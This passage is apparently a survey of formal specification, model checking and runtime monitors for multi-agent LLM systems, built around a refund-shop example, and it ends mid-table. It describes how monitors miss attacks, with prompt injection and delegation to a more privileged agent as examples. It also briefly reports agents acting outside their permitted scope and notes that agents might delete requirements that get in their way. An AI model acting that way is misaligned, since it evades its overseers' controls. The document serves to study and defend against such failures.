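In model checking, a program examines a model of the system before anything runs and searches for any possible run that breaks a rule. Fawcett and Konidaris (2026), in *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic*, write the condition for passing as

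*L*ₛ ∩ ¬*L*_f = ∅.

*L*ₛ is the set of runs that the system can produce, and ¬*L*_f is the set of runs that break the formula *f*. The system passes if no run is in both sets. Fawcett and Konidaris also require that the system can produce at least one run that satisfies *f*, since a system that can't do anything would otherwise pass.

Suppose the shop has two Payers, and each reads the refund record and then pays if it finds no entry. When both work on the same order, their four steps can occur in six sequences. In two of them, one Payer finishes before the other reads the record, and the customer gets one refund. In the other four, both Payers read the record before either pays, so the customer gets two refunds. A model checker would report one of these four sequences as a counterexample. Ordinary tests might miss the problem for months, because it occurs only when both Payers start at almost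 the same moment.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly. Three agents that take ten steps each can interleave their steps in 30!/(10!)³ ways, or about 5.6 trillion. Model checkers avoid examining most of these sequences separately by merging equivalent ones, as Langshaw's checker does.

Runtime monitoring is easier than model checking because a monitor follows only the run that happens. It can't detect a problem in advance, but it doesn't need an accurate model of the system, which helps with language models because their behaviour is hard to predict. For model checking, a cautious model of the shop would let each agent choose any action the harness permits. If the harness lets the Payer call the payment tool at any time, the model checker will immediately find the run "read, pay".

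### Rules for any orchestrator

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes two models that could serve as a basis for such checks. The first describes a host agent, an orchestrator that deals with the user. It works out what the user wants, finds suitable agents and tools in a registry, and splits the job into a graph of subtasks, some of which must wait for others. It then sends out the subtasks, collects the results and writes a reply.

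The second model follows a single subtask from creation to its final state. The Payer's subtask starts as *created*, then waits in *awaiting dependency* until the Checker has finished. It then becomes *ready*, *dispatching* while the host sends it to the Payer, *in progress*, and finally *completed*. If it goes to *failed* instead, the host may schedule a retry, choose a fallback agent, or give up. Giving up puts the subtask permanently in *error*. A user can also cancel the subtask.

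Allegrini and colleagues define 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for subtasks. They write them mostly in computation tree logic, which describes a branching tree of possible futures. The letter A means "in every future" and E means "in at least one", so AF *p* means that *p* eventually becomes true whatever happens. Some of the properties are:

| Property | Core of the formula |
|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a response. | AG(*request* → AF *response*) |
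| A subtask starts only after the subtasks it depends on have completed. | AG(*start* → *dependencies completed*) |
| The user gets a response only after the host has invoked every subtask. | AG(*response* → *all invoked*) |
| A subtask can complete only if it was in progress. | AG(*completed* → *previously in progress*) |
| The host can reach a state in which it replies. | EF *response* |

A trace alone can't refute the last property, because a run without a reply doesn't show that a reply was impossible. Allegrini and colleagues say this property makes a reply "always possible", but EF requires only that a reply is possible from the start. The formula for their description is AG EF *response*.

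The paper reports no model-checking run and no test on a running system. Its case study explains how the properties would restrict an attacker at four points in the architecture, and assumes that the module for vetting agents and tools works correctly. Extracting models from real code and searching them for violations remain future work.

A model checker would probably have found a conflict between the first three properties in the table. Suppose the Checker's subtask ends in *error*. Then the Payer's subtask, which depends on it, can never start. The host must invoke every subtask before it replies, so the customer never gets the response that the first property requires. The host could reply only if it made a new plan without the failed subtask.

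The 30 properties are also too general to protect the shop's money, because they apply to every job and can't include a rule that matters only to this one. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the Payer's subtask can go from *failed* to *retry scheduled* and back to *dispatching*. The customer then gets a second refund, and the run doesn't break any of the properties.

### What a proof about a plan covers

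Soteria, the system by He, Desai and colleagues, checks a plan for a single request. A language model writes the plan as a graph of states, tool calls and conditions. Dafny, a tool for verifying programs, then checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys every policy rule. If the plan fails, the model gets the error message and up to eight chances to correct the plan. In one example from the paper, Dafny rejects a plan for cancelling a flight because no path checks whether the passenger has already flown.

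Their rules are in first-order logic, which can refer to individual calls and compare the data in them. In this form, the shop's first rule is

∀*c*: Pay. ∃*c*′: Check. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.order = *c*.order ∧ *c*′.approved = true.

Every payment call *c* must come after a check *c*′ of the same order that approved the refund. (The symbol ≺ means "comes before".) Unlike the simple automaton, this version rejects a payment whose only earlier check refused the refund or was of somebody else's order.

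The proof assumes that each tool behaves as its contract states, that any step left to a language model meets its stated condition, and that the plan contains no loops. Soteria checks the language-model condition during the run. The assumption about tools is the most doubtful for payments. Soteria's strict mode permits only the actions in a verified plan, but it lets the model try again after a network timeout, so a plan with one payment can still lead to two.

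In Soteria's normal mode, the agent receives the plan as guidance and may depart from it. He et al. measured how much each part of the system contributes on 50 airline tasks. The table shows the share of tasks with no rule violations. Each row adds one part to the row above.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 54% |
| With verification by Dafny | 80% | 56% |
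| With a library of verified sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| With a runtime monitor | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the monitor. Verification helped only a little, since a correct plan gives little protection if the agent can ignore it.

#### Workflows in a proof assistant

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies reusable workflows instead of plans for single requests. It uses the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its library first checks a workflow's structure, for example that no step reads an unset variable. It then gives every step preconditions and postconditions, and proves that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps should have established.

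The shop's workflow would fail this check if the Payer's step required evidence of an approval but the earlier steps produced only a sum. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a workflow for repairing software. Its final step had to verify the repair using evidence from an earlier step but had no access to the earlier conversation.

The proof relies on an assumption called *LLMExec*, that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that meets the postconditions. This doesn't guarantee that the model will do so, so the proof shows that the workflow has no missing links, but any step may still go wrong in a particular run. The library therefore also searches recorded runs for the step that broke its postcondition, sometimes with another language model as the judge.

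To see whether the check was useful, Wang and colleagues generated 40 workflows and, for each of two benchmarks, selected three that passed the check and three that failed it. They ran the selected workflows with five models. On 50 difficult software issues, the workflows that passed solved 58.3% on average and those that failed solved 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the averages were 36.6% and 27.5%.

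These differences are large, but each side had only three workflows. Even if the check were worthless, all three passing workflows would outperform all three failing ones by chance in one of 20 such comparisons. The passing workflows for software also tended to have better retry loops and clearer variables, so passing may partly reflect general quality.

Wang and colleagues also used the diagnoses from failed runs to rewrite workflows, which raised the share of software issues solved by 7.47 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from retrying the same issues. In a fairer comparison, on 20 questions about AI papers that the models had first got wrong, rewriting with the formal diagnosis solved 7 percentage points more than rewriting without it, a difference of between one and two questions.

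### What a monitor guarantees

With its monitor on, Soteria had no violations in tests with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail and office-style computer work. The other methods that He and colleagues tested kept at most 93% of tasks free of violations.

A perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the experiment uses to count violations. The result shows that the monitor works, but it can't show whether the rules match the airline's policy. (He and colleagues corrected some of their formulas while auditing the results.)

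ContrAgent's rules are assume-guarantee contracts. For a refund limit, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee that the agent stays within the authorized amount. ContrAgent compiles each part into its own automaton, so a report can distinguish an agent that overpaid from a service that supplied bad data. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it reports the rule involved to the agent and removes the call from the trace. After a blocked second payment, the shop's run would continue from *paid*, not *violated*.

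The paper proves that, as long as the contract's assumptions hold, an auditor who replays a complete trace will find a violation of a safety property exactly when the live monitor would have found one. ContrAgent can also detect some sets of rules that no single run could satisfy. None of this proves that the rules are the right ones, and it all depends on the harness reporting every tool call faithfully.

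The developers tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, but only the first involved live agents:

| Benchmark | Material | Result with ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | 280 customer-service tasks with written procedures | Handled 98% of forbidden requests correctly, compared with 32% for an agent without the procedures |
| AgentDojo | Recorded runs of 22 models under attack from instructions hidden in tool results | Successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3% |
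| R-Judge | 571 recorded conversations, some of them unsafe | Found 87.0% of the unsafe ones, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct |
| τ²-bench | 4,464 recorded customer-service runs | Found many rule violations in runs that had reached the right final state |

On SOPBench, putting the procedures in the prompt was almost as safe, at 94%. With a weaker Gemini model, however, that figure fell to 45%, while ContrAgent stayed at 98%. On permitted requests, ContrAgent completed 90% of tasks with the stronger model, compared with 91% for the agent without procedures. The checks are also fast, with a median of about 0.6 milliseconds per call on the slowest benchmark.

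The 98% probably overstates how much the rules cover. When the developers replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs from many models, ContrAgent caught only about 75%. Giving it perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised that figure by just 0.3 percentage points. Most of the missed runs broke requirements that weren't in the contract library.

The AgentDojo result comes from replay, so it shows that a call would have been blocked but not what the agent would have tried next. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, an attacker may only want the agent to include a false statement in its reply, which a monitor of tool calls can't detect.

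The τ²-bench result depends heavily on one rule. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on none of them without a violation. Almost all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks correctly and without violations. An exact count of violations can therefore be a poor measure of how much harm they did.

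### What changes with several agents

The tests of Soteria, ContrAgent and Lean4Agent all used one agent at a time. This avoids several problems that the refund shop would have.

A trace lists events in a single sequence, but agents on different machines may act simultaneously. He and colleagues take their symbol ≺ from Leslie Lamport's 1978 work. In Lamport's definition, one event happens before another if the same agent did both in that order, if the first sends a message that the second receives, or if a chain of such links connects them. If neither event happens before the other, they are concurrent.

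Suppose the Payer sends the money without waiting for the Checker, and the check happens to finish a millisecond earlier. The log lists "check, pay" and satisfies the first refund rule, although the payment didn't depend on the check. Soteria's monitor compares positions in a single list, which is enough for one agent but would miss this mistake.

Agents also see different parts of the run. A monitor that receives only the Payer's calls has no record of any check, so it must either block every payment or rely on the Checker's note. A monitor for the whole shop must receive events from all three agents before the payment goes out.

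Some rules can't be checked from any single agent's trace. If two Payers each refund the same order once, each trace contains one payment and obeys the second rule, but the combined trace contains two and breaks it. To catch this, separate monitors would have to share a record of payments. They would also have to check that record and reserve the payment in a single uninterruptible operation, or two monitors could both check the record before either reserved the payment, and both allow a refund.

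Delegation can cause a similar problem. Allegrini and colleagues describe an agent that lacks access to a sensitive tool and gets another agent to use it through an innocent-sounding request. The Reader might ask the Payer to "test the connection" with a payment of 80 euros. Their property for vetted agents wouldn't stop this, because it checks only whether the Payer has passed validation, not who requested the payment.

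ContrAgent treats the actions of other agents as part of the environment, so the Checker's work would be an assumption in a Payer's contract. The hard part is splitting a rule for the whole shop into contracts for the Reader, the Checker and each Payer, so that the shop obeys the rule whenever all the agents keep their contracts. ContrAgent leaves this kind of decomposition to future work.

#### A logic for teams

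Fawcett and Konidaris designed TeamingLTL for groups of agents with different abilities and only local information. They argue that ordinary LTL treats a system as one fully observable whole, which makes rules for a team long and difficult to write. Their language adds operators for who has to do something:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *pay* | At least one agent in the group pays. |
| A *φ* | A single agent satisfies all of *φ*. |
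| E *φ* | Every agent satisfies *φ* individually. |
| [*φ*] | A team satisfies *φ*, and its members can't also belong to a neighbouring team. |
| 3*φ* | Three separate teams each satisfy *φ*. |

The designer writes the formula without naming any agents. A program translates it into ordinary LTL, and existing tools can then check a model against it or construct a controller that assigns the work. The translation saves the designer a lot of writing, because with five separate teams and 20 agents, the LTL version needs 200 conditions (10 pairs of teams × 20 agents) just to ensure that no agent belongs to two teams.

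This could help the shop ensure that different agents approve and pay a refund. The formula F *approve* ∧ F *pay* allows one agent to do both, while [F *approve*] ∧ [F *pay*] requires different agents without specifying which ones. The shop would still need a rule that the approver is human. Fawcett and Konidaris apply the language to shift coverage, emergency dispatch and recycling, in simulation and with physical robots.

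The choice of operator changes what the ban on second refunds forbids. E G(*pay* → ¬X F *pay*) limits each agent to one payment, so two Payers could still refund the same order once each. Without the E, the formula applies to payments by any agent and forbids a second one at a later step. It still allows two payments at the same step, because *pay* means only that at least one agent pays. The shop can prevent simultaneous payments by sending all payment calls through a single gateway that handles them one at a time.

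## Who writes the specification, and how can one tell whether it is right?

All the checks in the previous section start from a formula that somebody has already written. If the formula is wrong, a monitor will enforce the wrong rule, and a proof will show that the system obeys it. The refund shop's manager doesn't know temporal logic. An expert could write the specification for her, a language model could translate her request, or a program could infer the rules from the agents' code and past runs.

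### Rules from an expert

An expert's rules are usually readable, so an auditor can see why a rule blocked a payment. But they go out of date. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoSpec* that the rules stay the same while developers update the models, add tools and revise the prompts. If the shop later lets the Payer send vouchers, a rule about payments won't stop it from sending a second voucher for the same order.

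Dantas and colleagues argue that writing formal rules takes too much expert effort to be practical in every field where people use agents. An expert in logic may also know little about the shop. Only the manager can decide whether 30 euros for a scratch counts as a refund, and she may not think to tell the expert.

One way to save the expert's time is to divide the specification into parts. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes how this works when video games are tested with planning software. An expert describes the rules of a game once, and that description can be reused for hundreds of tests. The starting state comes directly from the game. Only the goal changes with every test, and a language model can translate it from the tester's own words.

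### Translation from prose

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for planning problems. A domain file lists the possible facts and actions, with the preconditions and effects of each action. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the manager wants order 17 paid and the customer told, the goal might be:

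```
(:goal (and (paid order17) (replied order17)))
```

Suppose a language model leaves out the payment and writes `(:goal (replied order17))`. The syntax is valid and the planner easily finds a plan to send a reply, but the file describes a different task from the intended one.

Dantas and colleagues cite results from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for translation into PDDL. GPT-4o, without special training, got the meaning right in only 24.8% of its translations, and Gemma 2 27B, after training on the task, did so in 34.2%. Both models date from mid-2024.

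The benchmark has 145,918 descriptions, which a program built from templates. They cover three simple worlds, in which a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles. To test a translation, Zuo and colleagues turn the generated file and a correct one into graphs. They add to each goal any facts that must also be true once it is reached, then check whether the objects can be paired so that the graphs match. Different names or a different order therefore don't count as errors.

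Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, far more than were correct. The models often declared object types in worlds that had none, probably because they had seen other versions of these well-known examples in training. These errors weren't misunderstandings of the description, and accuracy rose a lot when the researchers ignored the types.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems per run. Each model could revise its file up to twice after automatic checks. The table shows the share of final files with the right meaning.

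| Model | No worked example in the prompt | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The old figure no longer describes the best models, although a small, cheap model can still score that low. The revisions explain little of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got at least 93% right on the first attempt. A model that solves 60 out of 60 problems could still have a true error rate of up to about 5%.

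The test is also fairly easy, because the models receive a correct domain file and the descriptions, unlike the manager's request, contain nearly everything they need. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that another benchmark, Text2World, does require models to write the domain but doesn't check whether the resulting plans can be carried out.

The refund shop also needs sums and deadlines, which a later version of the language, PDDL 2.1, can express. On 60 such problems, 93% to 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. Many of the others may still be correct, so the true accuracy on these problems is unknown. On the Planetarium problems without a worked example, all of Opus 4.7's files had the right meaning, but only 76.7% matched the reference in this strict sense.

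Balyo and colleagues at the company Filuta AI tested six models from 2025 on requests that people wrote. Employees wrote 90 goals, more than half of them without any experience of PDDL and without seeing the domain file. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, so the correct response to those was to decline. The models responded correctly in 92% to 96% of cases.

The most worrying mistakes occurred when models wrote formal goals for requests that had no correct translation. Each model made two to four of these mistakes. In the shop, for example, the manager might ask the agents to be generous to loyal customers, although nothing in the records defines loyalty. A model that writes `(paid order17)` has replaced her request with a different one, and the planner won't detect the change. Such mistakes were much more common before Balyo and colleagues gave the models examples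 of reasons to decline.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

The same problem affects rules about a whole run. Let *large* mean "this step pays more than 100 euros" and *approve* mean "an employee approves the refund", in a run that handles one order. The manager wrote "Get approval for anything over 100", which a model might translate as

F *large* → F *approve*.

In words, if a run contains a payment above 100 euros, it also contains an approval. This is a reasonable reading of her sentence, but she wanted the approval to come first:

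(¬*large* U *approve*) ∨ G ¬*large*.

The table compares the translation with her intention for a refund of 150 euros.

| Run | What the manager wants | What the translated formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, then pay | Allowed | Allowed |
| Never pay | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay, never approve | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pay, then approve | Forbidden | Allowed |

Suppose the harness lets the Payer pay immediately but won't close the case until an employee has approved the refund. A model checker correctly reports that no complete run breaks the translated formula, but an employee who would have refused the 150 euros sees the case only after the Payer has paid.

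Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. It can be worse than having no proof, because the manager may stop checking the payments herself.

The intended formula can fail too, if the harness accepts the word "approved" from the Checker as an employee's approval.

Dantas and colleagues report that leading models translating into temporal logic produce valid syntax more than 90% of the time but get the meaning right less often. Some tools ask the user about ambiguous phrases or divide a long requirement into simpler ones. Both methods reduce errors, but the review found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. The newer PDDL results are consistent with this because they come from small worlds with a fixed vocabulary.

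### Inference from code and past runs

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers specifications to test multi-agent systems whose developers never wrote one. A language model reads the agents' prompts, descriptions, settings and code, and the framework's rules. It then writes down what each agent must do, which tools it should call, which agents depend on one another, and when the system must stop.

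FLARE runs the system many times with different models, temperatures and, where possible, agent orders. It keeps each test request fixed across these runs, because a new request might need a new specification. A language model then compares the logs with the specification, and a second model reviews the failures the first one reports.

One of the systems, ShortsMaker, produces short videos. Its director agent has to assemble the video and then end the run, but the settings don't let any agent speak twice in a row. The director therefore can't end the run right after assembling the video, and the system gets stuck in a loop.

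Hui and colleagues tested 16 small open-source applications of at most 550 lines of code each. Human reviewers accepted 61 of the 64 parts of the inferred specifications. FLARE reported 56 failures in the agents' behaviour and five crashes, while three general testing tools found only crashes. In one case, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome analysed Milan instead.

With Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1, FLARE reported 67 such failures instead of 56. The team attributes the increase to better reasoning. Some of the extra failures could also be false alarms, since a language model makes the final decision.

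The reviewers' verdict shows that the specifications agree with the code and prompts, but the code and prompts may not reflect what the users wanted. If the shop's developers forgot to mention approval, FLARE's specification would omit it too, and a payment of 500 euros without approval would pass the check. Still, FLARE does more than record what a system does, because the prompts it uses are evidence of what the developers intended. The loop in ShortsMaker counts as a failure only because the director's instructions were to end the run.

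A tool that learned only from past runs would not have this evidence. If the Payer had always paid before the check, the tool might infer that payment comes first. Ma and colleagues' AutoSpec avoids this mistake by using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

AutoSpec starts with an expert's rules and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each field, such as "this command is destructive" or "this is a temporary file". It collects the safe runs the rules blocked and the unsafe runs they missed. It then uses inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples, to find the predicates that best separate the two groups. It tests changes to the rules on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves the score. For example, a rule against destructive commands might gain an exception for temporary files.

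On 291 runs, the revised rules reached an F1 score of 0.98 for agents that execute code and 0.93 for agents that act in physical settings, such as household robots. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall *R*, the share of unsafe runs that the rules catch:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If precision and recall are both 93%, F1 is 0.93 and seven of every 100 unsafe runs are missed. False alarms fell by up to 94%, and the rules stopped changing within four or five rounds.

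In the shop, an expert might first block every payment that lacks approval. Employees would label small refunds as safe, and AutoSpec could add an exception for sums up to 100 euros, provided its library has a predicate for this. It can't learn anything about currencies without a predicate for them. Each rule also applies to only one event at a time, so a ban on second refunds needs a predicate such as "this order already has a refund entry".

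The labels record people's judgements, including bad ones. If employees regularly let unapproved refunds through for customers they know, AutoSpec may learn an exception the manager never wanted.

### How to check a specification

The manager doesn't need to know any logic to write examples of runs that the specification must accept or reject. Of the four runs in the approval table, only "pay, then approve" exposes the mistake. Correct past runs would never expose it, because a rule that is too loose accepts them all. Examples also miss any situation that nobody thought of. A program can help by comparing two independent translations and showing the manager a run on which they disagree, though it will miss a mistake that both contain.

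Another option is to translate the formula back into prose. The faulty approval rule becomes "If there is a payment above 100 euros, there is an approval", which sounds so much like the original request that the manager may well accept it. A language model might instead write "Payments above 100 euros require approval", which completely hides the rule's failure to specify an order. A fixed template for each operator would avoid this, but the sentences would be clumsy. Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the generated file to the user and correcting it in a dialogue, but they haven't tested this.

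A program can also search the specification for contradictions. Suppose the manager adds a rule that every refund due must go out within two working days. This conflicts with the approval rule whenever an employee takes longer than that to answer, and a program can find the conflict if the specification includes the possibility of late answers.

But a specification without contradictions can still be wrong. If a planner solves a PDDL problem, the goal is at least possible. Nearly all of GPT-4o's Planetarium files were solvable, but only about 26% of the solvable files were correct.

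Expert reviewers can notice errors of meaning that such programs miss, but they don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier judgments. Dantas and colleagues used written criteria to choose studies for their review. When three of them screened 37 papers again, all three agreed on 32. The reviewer who had made the original selection rejected three papers from it. A review of the shop's rules probably needs both an expert who can read the formulas and the manager, who knows what they should mean.

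A language model is a cheaper reviewer, but not necessarily a good one. A model's verdicts matched those of Rosa and colleagues on only 13 of 24 files, about what chance would give. The model accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The reviewer in their main experiments was GPT-4.1 mini, and a stronger model may do better.

Bad reviews can also introduce errors into correct files. On one set of problems about transport and satellites, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's files that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after revision. The model may have made changes to fix errors that weren't there.

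### When the requirements arrive late

People who do research or design may object that they can't state their goal until the work is under way. In *RepoMAS*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of tasks whose requirements emerge in stages. Their benchmark, ProgSpec, has 270 tasks in programming, mathematics and answering questions about documents. Of its 1,551 requirements, 23% are in the original request, and an agent could infer another 31% from the request or general knowledge. The remaining 46% typically become known during the work, for example when an agent reads a document or a test fails.

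RepoMAS, a multi-agent system, borrows its method from open-source software projects. It begins with a draft that lists the known requirements, the expected outputs and the ways to check them. When the system finds a missing requirement, a conflict or a failure during the work, it records an Issue, a structured report with the evidence. It then proposes a change to the draft or the plan, reviews the change, and reruns only the affected parts.

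In the shop, the Checker might find that the policy allows returns only within 14 days. An Issue would add the purchase date to the requirements, and the Reader would redo its part of the job.

The benchmark gives a requirement a weight of 1 if it is stated, 2 if an agent can infer it, and 3 if it emerges during the work. With GPT-4o mini, RepoMAS met 44.7% of the weighted requirements, compared with 38.3% for a single agent and 8.9% for MetaGPT. A system that met every stated requirement and no others would score about 10% if all tasks were pooled.

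The score fell to 30.8% when free-form notes replaced the structured Issues, and to 33.4% without the review of changes. Both scores are below the single agent's, so revising a task carelessly may be worse than not revising it. But GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a newer one might find more of the requirements without such a system.

These results only partly answer the objection. People compiled the full list of requirements for each task before the agents started, using sources such as project histories and documents. The request didn't mention these requirements, but they already existed. ProgSpec therefore doesn't test work in which the goal develops during the task.

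Agents that can revise a specification might also remove a requirement that gets in their way. The shop could let them add the 14-day rule to a draft but keep the approval limit in a separate file that only the manager can change.

Even when nobody can define success, a partial specification can fix the limits and interfaces. Suppose the manager asks the agents why lamp returns have doubled. She can't write a success predicate for a good explanation, but she can require that the agents only read the records, contact no customers, spend at most 20 euros, and list the order numbers behind every figure. A program can check all of these rules, so an auditor can tell whether a run stayed within its limits, but not whether the explanation is right.

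### What a specification costs

The measured overhead is mostly computing time. The models that Balyo and colleagues tested took 1.6 to 15.8 seconds on average to translate a goal. In the experiments by Rosa and colleagues, GPT-5.5 needed about 17 seconds for a Planetarium problem, including checks and revisions. The slowest combination of model and problem set averaged about six minutes.

The human work probably takes much more effort. Somebody has to write the domain file, label the runs and review the formulas, but nobody seems to have measured how long this takes. Dantas and colleagues describe the expert effort but don't quantify it.

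Whether the work pays off depends largely on how often the shop can reuse the specification. Suppose the expert and the manager spend 40 hours on the refund rules, at 50 euros an hour. That would cost 2,000 euros, as much as 25 mistaken second refunds of 80 euros. A shop that handles thousands of messages a month might recover that quickly, but for a job that runs only once, having a person check the output would probably be cheaper.

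## Does a formal specification make a multi-agent system safer?

The 40 hours of work on the refund rules would be worthwhile if the rules kept the shop's agents from doing harm. The argument that the rules can do this has four steps, and a formal specification supplies only some of them.

| Step | In the refund shop | Does a formal specification supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A violation exists only relative to a rule. | Two refunds for one order are a violation only if the shop forbids a second refund. | Yes, but a prose rule can do this too. |
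| A program can check only a rule that it can read. | "Never refund an order twice" becomes a condition on the refund record. | Yes. This is what formality adds. |
| The rule has to cover the harm. | A ban on second refunds doesn't stop a refund to the wrong customer. | Only if its author thought of the harm. |
| Something has to hold the system to the rule. | A monitor or the bank blocks the payment. | No. |

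An agent can cause harm without committing a violation. If the shop has no rule about customers' addresses, an agent that sends one customer's address to another harms the first customer but breaks no rule. A report of zero violations may mean only that the shop has few rules, so violation counts from systems with different rules can't show which system is safer.

A rule needs to be formal only if a program will check it. An employee can compare a prose rule with the refund record, but the shop needs a formal rule to get the same verdict every time, including at night and for thousands of payments.

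A specification can state limits on what agents may do, but those limits must be enforced separately. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents under evaluation had acted outside their permitted scope that July.

None of the four steps needs a complete task definition. The shop can ban second refunds without writing down its goal, budget or success predicate, but it needs those to check whether the agents still do their job once the ban is enforced.

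### The case for verifying what agents say

Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) state the strong position in the title of their paper, *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*. They argue that language models invent facts and contradict themselves, so an agent that has followed a protocol so far may break it in its next message. Older software agents had explicit representations of beliefs, goals and commitments that a program could inspect, but a language model has nothing comparable. They add that the European Union's AI Act turns principles such as robustness into legal duties, and that somebody will have to show that a system meets them.

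Their remedy is a verification agent that either questions the LLM agent or observes its conversation with a human. It translates the agent's statements into logic and checks that

*P* ∪ *D* ∪ *V* ⊬ ⊥,

which means that no contradiction follows from the rules of the conversation (*P*), the agent's statements (*D*) and the properties that the agent must have (*V*) taken together.

Suppose the verification agent asks the Checker about a refund of 150 euros. The Checker replies that the refund is approved because the customer reports an approval, and that the Payer may send the refund because it is approved. Together these statements imply that a customer's claim of approval is enough to release the money. If *V* rules this out, the three sets contradict one another and the Checker fails.

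A contradiction doesn't show where the fault lies. Nieves and colleagues list four possibilities, including that *V* itself is inadequate or too strict. They also leave open how to translate a model's noisy text reliably into logical statements. This is a harder form of the translation problem in the previous section, because the text comes from an unpredictable agent instead of a manager who can explain what she meant.

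The position paper reports no experiments. Its account of erratic models is a good reason to want some control outside the model, but it doesn't show that the control has to be dialogue verification. The method also examines assertions rather than the actions through which the shop loses money. For example, a Payer can send 80 euros twice without saying anything inconsistent. Both settings in the paper contain a single LLM agent, so the method would have to be extended to cover the Reader, Checker and Payer together.

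### Protection without a task definition

The shop could protect much of its money without defining the refund task. It could keep the payment tool away from the Reader, pay refunds from an account that never holds more than 1,000 euros, and have an employee look at every payment. The agents could then lose at most 1,000 euros before somebody refilled the account, however badly they misread the manager's request.

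Wibowo and Polyzos support part of this view. They want developers to build safety into a system's architecture, with access controls on what agents remember and guardrails outside the model. They also recommend ordinary code for tasks that don't need a language model, because every call to a model gives an attacker another opening. (They are not opponents of specification, as their contracts between workflow steps show.)

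Dantas and colleagues describe two working multi-agent systems, ResQConnect for disaster response and another for monitoring wildfires, that don't state any safety property in a formal language. Both run their steps in a controlled order, restrict the form of outputs with schemas and add explicit guardrails. Their developers report strong reliability in tests. This shows that people can build useful multi-agent systems without formal safety properties, but it is weaker evidence that the systems are safe, because a reliability test may not include the rare event that causes harm.

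A permission is a small formal rule, so the two camps disagree less than they appear to. A bank that rejects any payment above 100 euros from the Payer's account applies a condition that a program can read, regardless of the Payer's reasoning. Such a rule is easy to get right because it concerns one agent and one tool, but for the same reason it doesn't check what a payment is for. The Payer could still send 80 euros to the wrong customer, or refund the same order ten times.

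Human review can catch those mistakes, but if the shop pays 3,000 refunds a month and an employee spends three minutes checking each one, the review takes 150 hours a month. The employee also needs to know what a correct refund is, so the shop still relies on the definition it avoided writing for its agents, even if that definition stays unwritten.

### Counting tasks that end both safe and correct

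An agent that never pays anybody is safe and useless. To measure both sides at once, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, calculate a safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without any violation / all tasks.

Suppose the shop's agents handle 70 of 100 messages correctly, but break a rule in 15 of the 70, for example by paying before the check. The ordinary success rate is 70%, the safe success rate is 55%, and the remaining 15% are unsafe successes. The manager now adds a monitor that blocks every violation:

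| What happens after the monitor blocks a payment | Success rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agents do the check and then pay properly in 9 of the 15 cases. | 64% | 64% |
| The agents give up in all 15 cases. | 55% | 55% |
| The agents give up in all 15 cases, and the monitor also wrongly stops 5 correct refunds. | 50% | 50% |

When the monitor blocks an action, the safe success rate rises only if the agents then find a permitted way to finish the job. The rate falls whenever the monitor blocks an action it should have allowed.

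The measure can also stay the same when safety improves. In the second row it is 55% with or without the monitor, although the monitor prevents 15 violations. This happens because an unpaid refund and a double refund both count as failures, even though the shop would much rather have the unpaid one. To judge whether a monitor made it safer, the shop also has to look at the number of violations.

#### A household agent

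*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), an often-cited success, describes a monitor that tries to predict when an agent will reach an unsafe state. In one example, a simulated household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. An expert first defines the unsafe states. The team then records 30 runs of each task, describes each moment by a few true-or-false facts such as "the stove is on", and counts how often one state follows another. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of this change is about 17%.

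The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the run is to stay safe. If the result falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or warns it and lets it reconsider. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
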